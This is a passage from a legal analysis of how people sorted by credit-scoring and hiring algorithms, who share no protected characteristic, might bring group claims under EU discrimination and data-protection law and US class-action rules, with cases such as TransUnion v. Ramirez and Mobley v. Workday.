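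*A Theory of Group Privacy* instead bases a group right on each person's interest in the social identity she gains by taking part in groups, and argues that sorting can damage this identity even if she stays anonymous. That reasoning suits a congregation or a fan club, but the flagged applicants do not take part in anything together.

### Traits that nobody can change in practice

Wachter leaves privacy aside and argues that discrimination law should protect clusters, although she concedes that they fail its usual tests. Drivers of a particular car, for example, have no history of oppression, they rarely share a culture, and a model does not regard them as inferior. But she thinks the law also aims, as its theorists largely agree, to ensure that people can plan their lives and gain access to things like education, jobs, loans and housing. That requires criteria that are stable, open, sensibly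 connected to the decision and ethically acceptable. A pupil who knows that a university wants good grades can study for them.

The law distrusts criteria such as age because nobody can change them. Wachter argues that models produce traits that are just as fixed in practice, and calls this *artificial immutability*. She gives five reasons why people cannot control such traits, or even perceive them:

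- **Opacity.** People may not know which group they are in, what defines it or what it means for the decision.
- **Vagueness.** A bank may say that online behaviour counts without saying what good behaviour looks like.
- **Instability.** The criteria may change before anyone has time to adapt to them.
- **Involuntariness and invisibility.** Software may measure things that people do not control or notice, such as eye movements in a video interview.
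- **Lack of a social concept.** Some groups, such as people who share a pattern of clicks, match nothing for which there is a word.

The deposit cluster has several of these features. An applicant does not know that her car counts or how much, and next year's formula may differ. But she chose the car, and it is an easy trait to understand. The supplier could also weaken the argument by publishing the model's features and their weights and keeping the model unchanged for a few years. Wachter answers that disclosure helps only if people can use it to change the outcome. For a trait that depends on choice, such as owning a dog, she would ask whether it is reasonable to expect people to give it up. Few people would think it reasonable to make someone sell her car to get electricity on normal terms.

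A harder objection is that control is a poor guide to when companies may price by risk. Young drivers cannot change their age, yet many people accept charging them more for insurance. Wachter replies that her theory only identifies criteria that need a justification and leaves open whether the justification succeeds. She accepts, for instance, that airlines may require pilots to have good eyesight.

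She tests the justification against her earlier proposal for a "right to reasonable inferences". A company would have to show in advance that its data are an acceptable basis for a conclusion, that the conclusion is relevant and acceptable for the decision, and that its methods are accurate and reliable. The supplier could probably meet the last requirement, since flagged customers do default more often. The dispute would be over whether the type of car people drive is an acceptable basis for judging whether they pay their bills.

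If legislators or courts accepted the theory, a flagged applicant could bring her own claim under discrimination law, with its usual remedies of compensation and an order to stop. Wachter does not propose a new collective procedure, but the claims would have much in common because the supplier would give the same justification for all of them. A difficulty is that the formula was equally opaque to the 388,000 applicants who paid nothing. The flagged applicants differ in having been charged a deposit, so the supplier would have to justify the deposit.

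### Closed and open lists of protected grounds

The Court of Justice is unlikely to adopt Wachter's theory under the present directives, given how it has treated their lists of protected grounds. In Parris (2016), a man's civil partner could not receive a survivor's pension because they had formed their partnership after he turned 60, and the law had not recognised such partnerships earlier. Age and sexual orientation are both protected grounds, but the court held that they could not combine into a new ground when neither alone established discrimination.

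Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius point out that other European texts have more open lists, which they call semi-closed because the named grounds serve as benchmarks for new ones. Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights names grounds such as sex, race and property and ends with "or other status". The European Court of Human Rights, which applies the Convention, does not treat every difference as a status. Article 21 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids discrimination on "any ground such as" those it names.

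The European Court of Human Rights has read the phrase "other status" generously. In Clift v United Kingdom (2010), it accepted that a prisoner serving a long sentence had a different status from prisoners serving shorter or life sentences, who could obtain early release under other rules. It rejected the British government's argument that a status must exist independently of the treatment complained of. This matters for a cluster because its members may have nothing in common except that a model flagged them.

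Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius recommend a semi-closed list of discrimination grounds, with an open-ended option for companies to justify what they do. Claimants would no longer need to show that postcode or car type stands in for ethnicity. Treating different cases alike would also need a justification, so someone who has never missed a payment could object to a supplier treating her like people who have. Courts could gradually recognise groups such as the poor as deserving stronger protection.

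They admit that companies would be less certain about what they may do, and that courts might have to hear trivial complaints, for example about a small difference in tax between types of car. They answer that even such cases can reveal a more serious pattern. Courts can also vary how strictly they review a case, demanding weighty reasons only when a ground resembles those on the list.

Car type resembles none of the listed grounds, so the supplier would face a fairly lenient test. It would argue that riskier customers should provide more security so that reliable ones don't pay for other people's debts. That is a legitimate argument, but in the example, spreading the cluster's €600,000 in unpaid bills over all 400,000 applicants would cost each only €1.50.

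The deposit costs more than the debts it covers. The 11,400 flagged customers who pay their bills lose €80 each in interest, or €912,000 together, and the supplier can earn about as much by investing their money. A court could accept risk-based terms in principle and still find this disproportionate. If the supplier paid interest on the deposits, customers would avoid most of the loss and the supplier would keep its security.

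The existing open lists apply only in limited cases. Article 14 applies only alongside another Convention right, such as the protection of property, and a complaint to the European Court of Human Rights must be against a state, here for failing to protect its residents from the supplier. Article 21 applies only where a state or an EU institution is acting under EU law. Karsten Kaltoft, a Danish childminder who believed his municipality had dismissed him because he was obese, could not rely on the Charter's open list because the Court of Justice held that his case fell outside EU law.

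Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius therefore want national legislators to adopt a similar clause that people can rely on directly against companies as well as public bodies. Each flagged applicant could then sue individually, make the supplier justify the deposit, and seek whatever remedies national law provides. They leave enforcement aside, so their proposal does not help people who have only €80 at stake or do not know that a model flagged them.

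### One score used everywhere

Kathleen Creel, a philosopher, and Deborah Hellman, a legal theorist, doubt that an arbitrary decision in itself wrongs anyone. An employer who rejects a candidate because of a quirk in its software may be foolish, but in their view it generally has no special moral duty to be rational towards her. Another employer with different methods may hire her. Creel and Hellman see a wrong when many employers use the same algorithm, or different ones trained on the same data. The quirk then counts against her in every application and shuts her out of a whole field of opportunities without a good reason.

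Suppose that three electricity suppliers each refuse 3% of the same 400,000 applicants by mistake. If their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all three refuse the same person is 0.03³, or 27 in a million, so about 11 people cannot get a contract from any of them. If all three buy the same score, they refuse the same 12,000 people. Real markets fall in between, because separate models are often trained on similar records. But credit agencies sell their scores to many companies, and in Italy the same group's system screened applicants for both EstEnergy and Hera Comm.

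A score that predicts default is not arbitrary, so this argument gives no complaint to a customer whom everyone refuses because she really is likely not to pay. It works best for people refused because of an accident of the model, such as applicants close to the cut-off whom an equally good model would have accepted. For them Creel and Hellman recommend adding some randomness to the decisions, so that the same people are not refused every time. A supplier could, for example, accept a random share of the applicants just beyond its cut-off. It would lose little by doing so, because these applicants carry almost the same risk as those just inside the cut-off.

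The claimants would be the people every company refused, a much smaller group than the people any one company flagged. Finding them would require records from several companies. No single supplier would have caused the whole harm, so the seller of the score would be the natural defendant, and the main remedy would be a change in how it and its customers make decisions. EU law already gives every household a right to be supplied with electricity at reasonable prices, so a household that no company will supply can complain whether or not the score was arbitrary. This argument helps the deposit applicants least, because they did get electricity.

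### Suing without an identified victim

None of these arguments settles who can sue on the cluster's behalf. Discrimination law has partly solved this problem, because some European countries let an organisation sue without naming a victim, as the unions did against Deliveroo. Two judgments of the Court of Justice show how far this right extends.

A director of Feryn, a Belgian company that installed garage doors, said publicly that it was looking for fitters but could not hire "immigrants" because customers did not want them in their homes. Belgium's equality body sued, but a labour court dismissed the case because nobody had shown that a particular person had applied and been turned down because of their ethnic origin. In 2008 the Court of Justice held in Feryn (C-54/07) that the statement was itself direct discrimination, even without an identifiable victim, since it was likely to put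 people off applying. Member states could let an organisation bring such a case. The court suggested penalties including publication of the ruling at the employer's expense, an order to stop the discrimination and damages for the organisation.

NH (C-507/18), decided in 2020, went a little further. An Italian lawyer said in a radio interview that he would never hire a gay person at his firm, which was not recruiting at the time. An association of lawyers that defends LGBTI rights sued, and the Italian courts awarded it €10,000. The Court of Justice held that EU law covered the remark if its link with the firm's recruitment was more than hypothetical. It also held that Italy could give such an association automatic standing to sue and claim damages where nobody could identify an injured person.

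This reasoning might also apply to a cluster, since a supplier that announced that drivers of a certain car must pay €1,000 would also deter people whom nobody could name. But both judgments depended on a protected ground. If the Belgian director had said that customers disliked fitters who drove a certain car, the equality body would have had no complaint under EU discrimination law. The ground also helped determine who could speak for the victims. The Italian association could show a connection with them because its purpose was to defend people of a particular sexual orientation, but no association exists to defend people whom a supplier's model will flag next month.

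An open list of protected grounds could make the treatment unlawful, and a general consumer organisation could bring the claim, because its purpose does not depend on naming the cluster. Some scholars would also amend the GDPR and the AI Act to cover groups made by models, and the EU is due to evaluate both laws in 2028. Even if a legislature combined an open list with a right for such organisations to sue, the remedies in Feryn and NH would mainly serve to stop the practice and deter other companies. The damages in NH went to the association, so the flagged applicants would need another procedure to recover their €80.

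## Getting a class certified in the United States

A class action in an American federal court can compensate the flagged applicants themselves. Under Rule 23 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a class does not have to match a protected characteristic. People who paid the same unlawful bank fee can form one even if they have nothing else in common. The members must share a question of law or fact, and a group inferred by a model can have one because a single formula sorted all its members.

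A judge has to *certify* the class before the case can go ahead as a class action. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Considers Whether Federal Courts May Certify Class Actions*, this takes a "rigorous analysis" of Rule 23's conditions, so plaintiffs need evidence as well as a plausible complaint. Twelve regional appeals courts, called circuits, interpret the rule, and they disagree on several points that matter to a group inferred by an AI model.

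### Four conditions for every class

*Numerosity* means that the class is too large for every member to join the case by name. Courts usually accept classes of forty or more, so the 12,000 flagged applicants qualify easily.

*Commonality* requires a question whose answer settles something central to every member's claim at once. The Supreme Court set out this test in Wal-Mart v. Dukes (2011), in which about 1.5 million women claimed that Wal-Mart paid and promoted women less than men. The Court held that sharing a protected characteristic and an employer was not enough. Wal-Mart had left pay and promotion decisions largely to local managers, so proof that one manager was biased did not show that a manager in another state was.

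The Court also explained that a biased test or evaluation method can link employees' claims in a class action if the employer applies it to everyone, but Wal-Mart had no such method. A scoring model is such a method. The electricity supplier ran the same formula on every applicant, so the question of whether it was entitled to use their addresses has the same answer for the whole cluster.

That advantage disappears if staff make the real decision. Greenberg Traurig's *Class Action Litigation Newsletter Summer 2026* describes Turner v. Liberty Mutual, a 2026 case in which a federal court refused to certify a class of former employees suing over promises about medical benefits, because their claims depended on what company representatives had told each person. The deposit claimants would have the same problem if clerks had negotiated each deposit by phone.

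*Typicality* means that the named plaintiff's claim is like those of the other class members. The same model should have scored her, and the supplier should have demanded a deposit because of that score. If she also owes the supplier money from an earlier contract, the supplier will argue that it would have asked her for a deposit anyway, and the trial could become a dispute about her debts.

*Adequacy* means that the named plaintiff and her lawyers will represent the others properly. Rule 23 doesn't require members to choose a representative or even know one another, so a cluster's lack of leaders doesn't prevent it from meeting this requirement. The judge decides whether the named plaintiff is suitable and appoints the lawyers.

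Members' interests can still conflict. If the supplier drops addresses from its model, an applicant flagged mainly for her address may avoid the deposit next time, while one flagged for his car may not. But everyone who paid would like to recover the interest lost on their deposit, so the conflict matters more when the class seeks an order to change the model than when it seeks compensation. Courts also look for actual rather than potential conflicts. In Mongue v. Wheatleigh (2026), the First Circuit approved a settlement although the same lawyer represented the class and three individual plaintiffs, because nothing showed that he had sacrificed the class's interests.

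### Injunctions, damages and single issues

A class must also fit one of the types in Rule 23(b). Rule 23(b)(2) covers classes that want a court order, such as an injunction against using the model, where the company has treated the whole class on the same basis. Members cannot opt out, and the court need not notify them. Rule 23(b)(3) covers classes that want damages. Common questions must *predominate* over individual ones, and a class action must be *superior* to other ways of handling the dispute. Members get the best notice practicable and can opt out.

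The deposit claimants cannot recover their €80 through an injunction class. In Dukes, all nine justices agreed that the women could not claim back pay through such a class, because the court would have to calculate each woman's amount separately. The claimants therefore need a damages class. Superiority should be easy to show, since hardly anyone would sue alone for €80, but predominance will be harder.

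One algorithm can support an injunction class without supporting a damages class, as in Oliver v. Navy Federal Credit Union. The mortgage applicants allege that the lender runs every applicant's data through one secret underwriting algorithm that disadvantages minorities. They proposed a class of all minority applicants since 2018 whom the lender had refused, offered worse terms or served more slowly. The trial judge struck out the class claims before the plaintiffs had seen any of the lender's documents.

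In February 2026 the Fourth Circuit restored the injunction class by two votes to one but left the damages class struck out. Maatman, Bjork and Sheridan (2026), in *Fourth Circuit Splits The Baby In Deciding That Virginia District Court Erred*, explain that the majority found the injunction claims more cohesive than the damages claims, which involved different mortgage products with different requirements. According to CU Times' *Virginia's Fourth Circuit Judges Split Ruling in Navy Federal's Discrimination Case* (2026), the court thought certification could depend on whether the algorithm produces a disparate impact. The electricity claimants are better placed to get a damages class certified, because they all applied for the same thing and paid the same deposit.

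The opinion also helps people who can't yet describe their cluster. It holds that a judge may refuse certification before discovery only if the complaint fails Rule 23's conditions as a matter of law. Navy Federal Credit Union told the Supreme Court in April, in its *Application for first extension of time to file cert petition* (2026), that it would seek review because the ruling conflicts with First Circuit law.

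An injunction class needs a named plaintiff whom the model is still likely to harm. In Farella v. Benton County District Court (2026), as Greenberg Traurig reports, the Eighth Circuit ordered the dismissal of a challenge to bail hearings held without defence lawyers, because the detainees could only speculate that they would face the same judge again. An applicant who has her electricity and her deposit back is in much the same position. Someone who is about to move house and must apply to the supplier again would be a better plaintiff.

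Rule 23(c)(4) allows a court to certify a class on a single issue and leave the rest to individual cases. In McReynolds v. Merrill Lynch (2012), about 700 black brokers challenged company-wide policies on forming teams and sharing out clients. The Seventh Circuit let them litigate as a class whether the policies had a disparate impact, and left each broker's losses for later. This can work for rejected job applicants, who may each have lost a salary, but few electricity customers would bring an individual case over €80.

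### Three definitions of the deposit class

The claimants have to define their class before anyone has proved anything, and the wording determines whom the judgment binds. If they define it as "everyone whom the supplier unfairly flagged", the court can't tell who belongs until it has decided whether the flagging was unfair. If the supplier wins, the class has no members, and every applicant is free to sue again. Lawyers call this a *fail-safe class*. Part of the definition in Oliver has a similar weakness, since it includes people who received worse terms than "similarly situated non-minority applicants", and the case is about whether the lender treated similar people differently.

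A second definition could list features, such as driving certain cars and living in certain postcodes. It doesn't assume the verdict, but it fits the cluster badly. In the earlier example, more than four in ten people who matched such a definition had never had to pay a deposit. The fit would change after the next retraining, when the model flagged new applicants, and would probably get worse.

The third definition covers "everyone whose logged score was at or above the cut-off then in use, between 1 March 2024 and 28 February 2026, and whom the supplier asked for a deposit". It avoids both problems because membership can be determined from the supplier's own records and doesn't depend on who wins. The words "then in use" let the claimants file before they know the cut-off and keep the definition accurate if a manager changes it. The dates exclude people whose claims are too old. The last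 condition excludes anyone whose deposit a clerk waived, and the definition of a damages class would also require that the person paid.

Courts also ask whether a class is *ascertainable*. The Third Circuit requires a reliable and practical way of identifying the class members. The Tenth Circuit rejected that extra test in Cline v. Sunoco (2025) and asks only for a clear definition based on objective criteria. It applied this rule in Rider v. OXY USA (2026), where oil companies had objected that finding the members would mean checking the title to each piece of land. According to Greenberg Traurig's summary, neither gaps in the companies' records nor the volume of records could defeat certification.

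The third definition should pass either test if the scoring log still exists. If the supplier has deleted it, the supplier could benefit from its own poor record-keeping under the Third Circuit's approach, while the claimants could rely on payment records or a reconstruction of the model under the Tenth Circuit's.

### TransUnion v. Ramirez

Even a well-defined class can fail if its members have no injury that a federal court recognises. In 2011 Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car in California. The dealership ran a credit check with TransUnion, one of the three big American credit agencies, and the report contained an alert linking him to a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. According to LexPlug's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez*, the salesman told him he was on a "terrorist list" and refused to sell him the car, so his wife bought it instead.

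TransUnion had compared only first and last names, and marked anyone whose name was similar to one on the list as a "potential match". Ramirez sued under the Fair Credit Reporting Act on behalf of 8,185 people with such alerts in their files. They shared no protected characteristic, only names that a crude matching rule had picked out, so they were a cluster in the sense used here. The trial judge certified the class. According to National Review, the jury awarded it more than $60 million, which the Ninth Circuit cut to about $40 million.

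The class claimed that TransUnion had not used reasonable procedures to keep its files accurate. It also made two claims about the format of letters the company had sent to members who asked to see their files. In 2021 the Supreme Court decided five to four that most of the class had no standing to bring any of the three claims.

For the accuracy claim in *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez*, the U.S. Supreme Court asked whether TransUnion had passed the alert on. The majority found that TransUnion had given businesses misleading reports on 1,853 class members, who had therefore suffered a harm similar to defamation, which American courts have long recognised. The files of the other 6,332 contained the same alert, but TransUnion had not sent them to any business in the period covered by the case. The majority compared this to writing a defamatory letter and leaving it in a desk drawer.

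The 6,332 also argued that the alerts put them at risk of a future refusal. The Court replied that a risk of future harm can justify an injunction but not, by itself, damages, and that they had not shown the risk ever materialised. Only Ramirez had standing over the letters, because nobody else had shown that the faulty format caused them any harm. Justice Clarence Thomas dissented, joined by the three liberal justices. According to Law Street Media's *SCOTUS Narrows Class on Standing Basis in 5-4 TransUnion Credit Reporting Case*, he objected that the majority was overriding rights that Congress had created.

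The ruling leaves most people whom a model scores without a damages claim in federal court. The 388,000 applicants who paid no deposit may have had their addresses processed unlawfully, but their scores stayed in the supplier's files and they lost no money. A flagged applicant who got a waiver also lost no money. The 12,000 who paid have a much stronger claim because losing the use of €1,000 for two years is a financial loss, however small.

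If a credit agency sold the score to the supplier, a third party has seen it, as with Ramirez's report. But the comparison with defamation may still fail, because the alert suggested something false about him, whereas an accurate forecast that someone belongs to a group with a 5% default rate does not. People refused outright, like the Italian energy customers, could rely on the refusal as their harm. Those who object only to secret scoring, as in the Eightfold case, would have to show how the secrecy harmed them.

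### Classes with uninjured members after Labcorp

TransUnion requires every class member to have standing to collect damages, but the Court did not decide in that case whether a judge may certify a class that includes some people without standing. It took up that question in Labcorp v. Davis, in which blind patients sued the laboratory company because they could not use its touchscreen check-in kiosks without help. According to Crowell & Moring's *Supreme Court Dismisses Cert Petition On Uninjured Class Members As Improvidently Granted*, Labcorp objected that the class included patients who had never wanted to use a kiosk. The patients' lawyers replied that the trial judge had since changed the class definition, so there was nothing left to decide about the old one.

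In June 2025 the Court dismissed the case without deciding the question. Only Justice Brett Kavanaugh dissented, writing that a court may not certify a damages class that includes uninjured people. The circuits therefore still disagree, and *Justices' LabCorp Punt Leaves Deeper Class Cert. Circuit Split* (Rutner and Bertino, 2025) describes the split as deeper than before.

TCPAWorld's *SCOTUS Declines to Decide Fate of Classes With Uninjured Members* (2025) reports that, as Labcorp described the positions, the Second and Eighth Circuits do not allow a class that includes uninjured people. Other circuits accept a few uninjured members but reject a class with more than a minimal number. The First Circuit rejected a class in 2018 in which about 10% of members were uninjured, and the D.C. Circuit rejected one in 2019 in which 12.7% were. The Ninth Circuit, by contrast, held in the Labcorp case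 that a class can be certified even if it has more than a minimal number of uninjured members (Clifford Chance, *Supreme Court Leaves Key Class Certification Issue Unresolved*, 2025).

Suppose the supplier's staff waived the deposit for 600 of the 12,000 flagged applicants. A class of "everyone flagged" would then be 5% uninjured. It would fail in the Second Circuit, be borderline in the First and probably survive in the Ninth. Adding "and who paid" would exclude those 600 and avoid the dispute. Adding the same words to the class defined by car type and postcode would exclude everyone who was never flagged, but that class would still leave out flagged applicants with other car types or postcodes.

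Classes that seek only an injunction face an easier test, because a judge may certify one if at least one member has standing. The D.C. Circuit applied this rule in 2026 when it upheld a class of migrants challenging limits on asylum.

### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley's case against Workday has gone further than any other American case in seeking a class over an AI screening tool. Employers use Workday's software to collect and sort job applications. According to *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate* (Columbus' BIN 1230, 2026), the plaintiffs cite testimony that people submitted more than 356 million applications through the software in 2024 and employers made more than 27 million offers. That is about 13 applications per offer, so a rejection by itself is weak evidence of bias. Mobley sued in 2023. In 2024, Judge Rita Lin dismissed his claims of intentional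 discrimination but allowed him to argue that Workday, acting as the employers' agent, had caused a disparate impact.

His lawyers first sought a group claim for age discrimination. The federal law against age discrimination in employment borrows a procedure from wage law called a *collective action*, which people must opt in to join. The plaintiffs must show only that the members are "similarly situated", a term the statute does not define. Courts in the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, decide this in two steps. At first, the plaintiffs need only plausibly allege a similarity that matters to the claim, and the judge can then let them notify potential members. After discovery, the company can ask the judge to examine the evidence more strictly and break up the collective.

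The standard for a collective action is lower than Rule 23's, partly because a collective binds only people who have signed up. A Rule 23 damages class binds everyone who does not opt out, including people who never saw the notice, so the judge must first find that predominance, adequacy and the other conditions are met. Some circuits, including the Fifth and Sixth, require stronger evidence than the Ninth before notice goes out.

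On 16 May 2025 Judge Lin gave preliminary approval to the collective Mobley had proposed. It covered everyone aged 40 or over who had applied through Workday's platform since 24 September 2020 and whom it had "denied employment recommendations", according to Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit*. Workday objected that it made no recommendations, according to the blog Labor and Employment Law Insights, but its website and discovery answers suggested that the software rated candidates as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Workday also said that members had different qualifications and that some had got interviews. The judge held that the alleged injury was having to compete on unequal terms, which all members shared.

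Workday then objected to the size of the collective. It said that employers had rejected about 1.1 billion applications through its system in the period, and that it might have to notify hundreds of millions of people. The first figure overstates the number of people, since one person can send hundreds of applications. The judge rejected the objection. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) quotes her as saying that "Allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice".

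People had until 7 March 2026 to join the case, and more than 15,000 did. Even if only 10 million were eligible, about one in 670 joined. Opt-in cases often attract few people, and most applicants here could not know whether the software had scored them.

On 22 June 2026 Judge Lin allowed claims against Workday under California's employment discrimination law to proceed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, explain that the plaintiffs alleged that Workday designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters, so it didn't matter that many applicants lived elsewhere. This could help with certification, because a nationwide class is easier to manage under one state's law than under fifty. Judge Lin also kept the claim about employment gaps, but dismissed one about Asian American applicants because the plaintiff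 had added it without permission. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reported Workday's response that the claims were false and that its tools look only at job qualifications.

On 14 September the plaintiffs asked the judge to certify Rule 23 classes. The federal laws on race, sex and disability discrimination have no opt-in procedure like the one for age, so those claims depend on certification. On 10 November Workday opposed the request and asked the judge to break up the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports Workday's argument that there is "no evidence" its AI ever scored, sorted or screened the overwhelming majority of the 15,000. The judge will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

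Workday's argument about missing scores is serious because the collective includes only people whom its AI features processed. If Workday or the employers kept logs, matching people against them would show who belongs. Otherwise, the plaintiffs may have to rely on which employers had turned the features on and when.

Workday also says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data from discovery don't include it. Members of the collective can supply their own birth dates, but measuring a disparity also requires the ages of the applicants they competed against. An expert might estimate those ages from graduation years on CVs.

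### Customers' settings and model versions

A company that sells software to many customers can argue that there was no single practice to challenge. Workday says that more than 11,500 organisations use its software, that two different companies built the three features in dispute, and that each customer decides whether to enable them and how to configure them. Bot Mutiny reports that Workday also says applicants in the case got the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a feature and from nearly 500 that had not. If so, fewer than one in five of those employers used the tools at issue. But these counts cannot show whether the tools lowered older applicants' chances at the employers that used them, because most applicants are rejected either way.

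In 2025 Judge Lin answered the argument about settings by saying that common evidence could show how the system worked and how much of any disparity came from employers' own preferences. Midpage's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* lists Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo (2016) among the cases she relied on, for the point that failure to prove a common question defeats every class member's claim. If Workday can prove that its features have no effect on older applicants, it should win against the whole group, which is a reason to decide the question for everyone at once.

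At the second step, judges look more closely at differences among members. In 2026 a court in Missouri decertified a collective of more than 3,700 hospital workers suing over unpaid meal breaks because supervisors had applied the rules differently, as Greenberg Traurig reports. Law360's *DaVita Wins Bid To Decertify 1,300-Member Collective* describes a similar ruling about kidney-care staff. Claimants suing a software company can reduce this risk by limiting the class to customers that used the same feature with the same settings, although this makes the class smaller.

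The electricity supplier makes its own decisions, so it cannot blame customers' settings, but it may have used several versions of its model. In Overby v. Anheuser-Busch (2026), the Fourth Circuit cancelled a class of brewery workers because their duties varied too much, and suggested subclasses. The deposit claimants could form one subclass for each version of the model, each with its own named plaintiff. They would need two subclasses if the supplier retrained the model once in the two years, but 24, with about 500 flagged applicants in each, if it retrained every month. Challenging something that never changed, such as the use of addresses or the rule that a high score leads to a deposit, would be simpler.

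### Members who would have paid anyway

The supplier can also argue that many of the flagged applicants would have paid a deposit under a lawful model. Clippinger v. State Farm (2026) shows how this defence can defeat a class even when software treated everyone alike. When the insurer paid for written-off cars, it reduced its estimate of their value by a "typical negotiation adjustment". The trial judge thought the court could recalculate each payment without the adjustment. The full Sixth Circuit disagreed, Greenberg Traurig explains, because the insurer could argue that a particular owner had still received the car's true value, and the court would then have to assess that car's condition and mileage.

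A claim that the deposit was too high for each applicant's real risk would fail in the same way, because it would require working out 12,000 real risks. A claim that the supplier should not have used addresses is easier to certify, because rerunning the model with every address set to the same value shows which members would still pass the cut-off. In Dukes, the Supreme Court criticised plans to try a sample of claims and apply the average result to the rest, because the company must be able to defend itself against each claim. The rerun preserves that right, since it uses every member's own data and the supplier can check each result. The supplier might still argue that a clerk with other information would have demanded the deposit, but it would have to explain why no clerk ever did.

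### Arbitration clauses

A company can avoid certification if its contracts require customers to take disputes to a private arbitrator one at a time. In AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion (2011), the Supreme Court held that states cannot refuse to enforce such clauses merely because they rule out class actions. Two years later, in American Express v. Italian Colors, it enforced one even though proving an individual claim would cost more than the claim was worth, as it would for the €80 claims.

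A ruling against an arbitration clause in one person's arbitration does not free others from the clause. In O'Dell v. Aya Healthcare (2026), four nurses from a staffing agency arbitrated first, and the arbitrators split two to two on whether the agency's clause was enforceable. The trial judge relied on the two rulings against the agency to free 255 other employees from their clauses. The Ninth Circuit reversed because each of those employees had agreed to a separate arbitration. The agency has also challenged an order to notify 400,000 workers of a collective action before the court considers arbitration. Law360's *Aya Health Tells 9th Circ. It Needn't Seek Suits Against Itself* reports the agency's complaint that the order amounts to making it solicit lawsuits against itself.

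Claimants have several possible replies to an arbitration clause. An applicant whom a supplier refuses never signs a customer contract, though the application form may contain its own clause. A job applicant's arbitration agreement with an employer does not automatically protect the company that supplied the software. Federal law bans mandatory arbitration clauses in home mortgages, so they are not an obstacle in cases like Oliver. If the supplier introduced its clause partway through the period covered by the claim, the claimants can limit the class to people who applied earlier.

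Where an arbitration clause is valid, lawyers sometimes file thousands of individual claims at once, because the company pays most of the fees under many arbitration schemes. They can file only for clients they have found and signed up, so this tactic would probably reach few members of an inferred group.

Time limits add to the risk. A rule from American Pipe v. Utah (1974) pauses the time limit on members' own claims while a proposed class action is pending. In Grace v. RTX (2026), the Fourth Circuit held that the time limit starts running again as soon as the judge refuses certification, even if the plaintiffs appeal. A flagged applicant who has never heard of the case will not know that this has happened.

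## Bringing a data-protection or consumer action in Europe

Arbitration clauses are less of an obstacle in the European Union than in the United States, because courts can refuse to enforce contract terms that push consumers into arbitration. An organisation can bring the case in place of a flagged applicant under data-protection law, consumer law or both. Under either, it is fairly easy to seek an order against the supplier's model. Getting money for people who have never heard of the case is much harder, and may be impossible under data-protection law.

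### Suing with and without a mandate

Article 80(1) of the GDPR lets a data subject give a *mandate*, an express authorisation to act for her, to a non-profit organisation that has public-interest aims and is active in protecting people's data rights. The organisation can then complain to a data-protection authority or sue the company on her behalf, and it can claim her compensation if national law allows this. Each member of an inferred group has to authorise the organisation herself, which a flagged applicant can't do unless she knows that something happened to her.

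Article 80(2) lets member states allow such organisations to act without a mandate when they consider that a company has infringed people's rights. It covers complaints and lawsuits but does not mention compensation. States do not have to use this option, so an organisation can have this power in one country but not in another.

The Court of Justice explained the scope of the power in two rulings on the same German case. The consumer federation vzbv sued Facebook's owner, Meta, over the App Center, where users could play free games supplied by other companies. By starting a game, a user allowed its supplier to collect her data and post on her behalf. No user had asked vzbv to sue. In April 2022 the court held in C-319/20 that national law may let a consumer organisation bring such a case. vzbv had to show only that the processing could affect the rights of identified or identifiable people,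 not that Meta had harmed a particular user. Describing a category or group of those people could be enough, without identifying them in advance.

This suits a cluster well, because an organisation could sue over "everyone whom the supplier's model flagged" without knowing any of their names. The claim still requires some processing of real people's data, so the organisation would have no grounds to sue a supplier that had built a model from anonymous statistics and never run it on an applicant.

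The German Federal Court of Justice then asked whether a failure to inform users counts as an infringement "as a result of the processing", the wording of Article 80(2). In July 2024 the EU Court of Justice held in C-757/22 that it does. An organisation can therefore sue a supplier for not telling applicants how it uses their data, even if none of them has noticed. Both rulings concerned orders to stop a practice, and neither decided whether an organisation may collect damages for people who have given it no mandate.

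### The Representative Actions Directive

The EU's Representative Actions Directive, which member states had to apply from June 2023, requires them to let qualified entities sue companies that harm consumers by breaking any of the laws it lists. The list includes the GDPR, and Article 110 of the AI Act added that Act. Spain is the only member state that has not finished writing the directive into national law. BEUC's *From collective harm to redress* (2026), a newsletter from the umbrella group of European consumer organisations, attributes the delay partly to disagreement over a proposed opt-out model.

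To sue in another member state, a qualified entity must be non-profit, have protected consumers publicly for at least twelve months, and be independent of businesses with a financial interest in the case. Courts elsewhere must then accept its status. According to Houthoff's *Supreme Court rules on jurisdiction, representativeness and similarity* (2026), the Netherlands has nine such entities, five of which specialise in privacy. Courts can still ask about an approved entity's funding. In May 2026 the Amsterdam District Court accepted the status of one of the nine, SOMI, in a case against the social network X, but asked for more information about its funding arrangements because they also paid for its other lawsuits.

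For an injunction, the entity does not have to prove that anyone lost money or that the company was at fault, and no consumer needs to sign up. For redress, such as compensation or a refund, consumers must express their wish to take part "explicitly or tacitly". This phrase lets states choose between opt-in and opt-out for their own residents. The court does not need to name the consumers who will benefit, but it must at least describe the group.

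Two rules in the directive could also help people who do not know that a model flagged them. Once the entity has produced the evidence it can reasonably obtain, a court can order the company to disclose more, within the limits of national procedure. After a final ruling, the court must normally make the company inform the consumers concerned at its own expense, individually where appropriate. A supplier that kept a scoring log could use it to notify all 12,000 people individually.

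The AI Act's place on the list adds little for now, because most of the duties claimants would want to cite, such as those on data quality and human oversight, have been postponed to December 2027. Proving a breach would also not be enough for compensation, because the directive only provides a procedure, and the right to damages must come from other laws.

### People whom neither law covers

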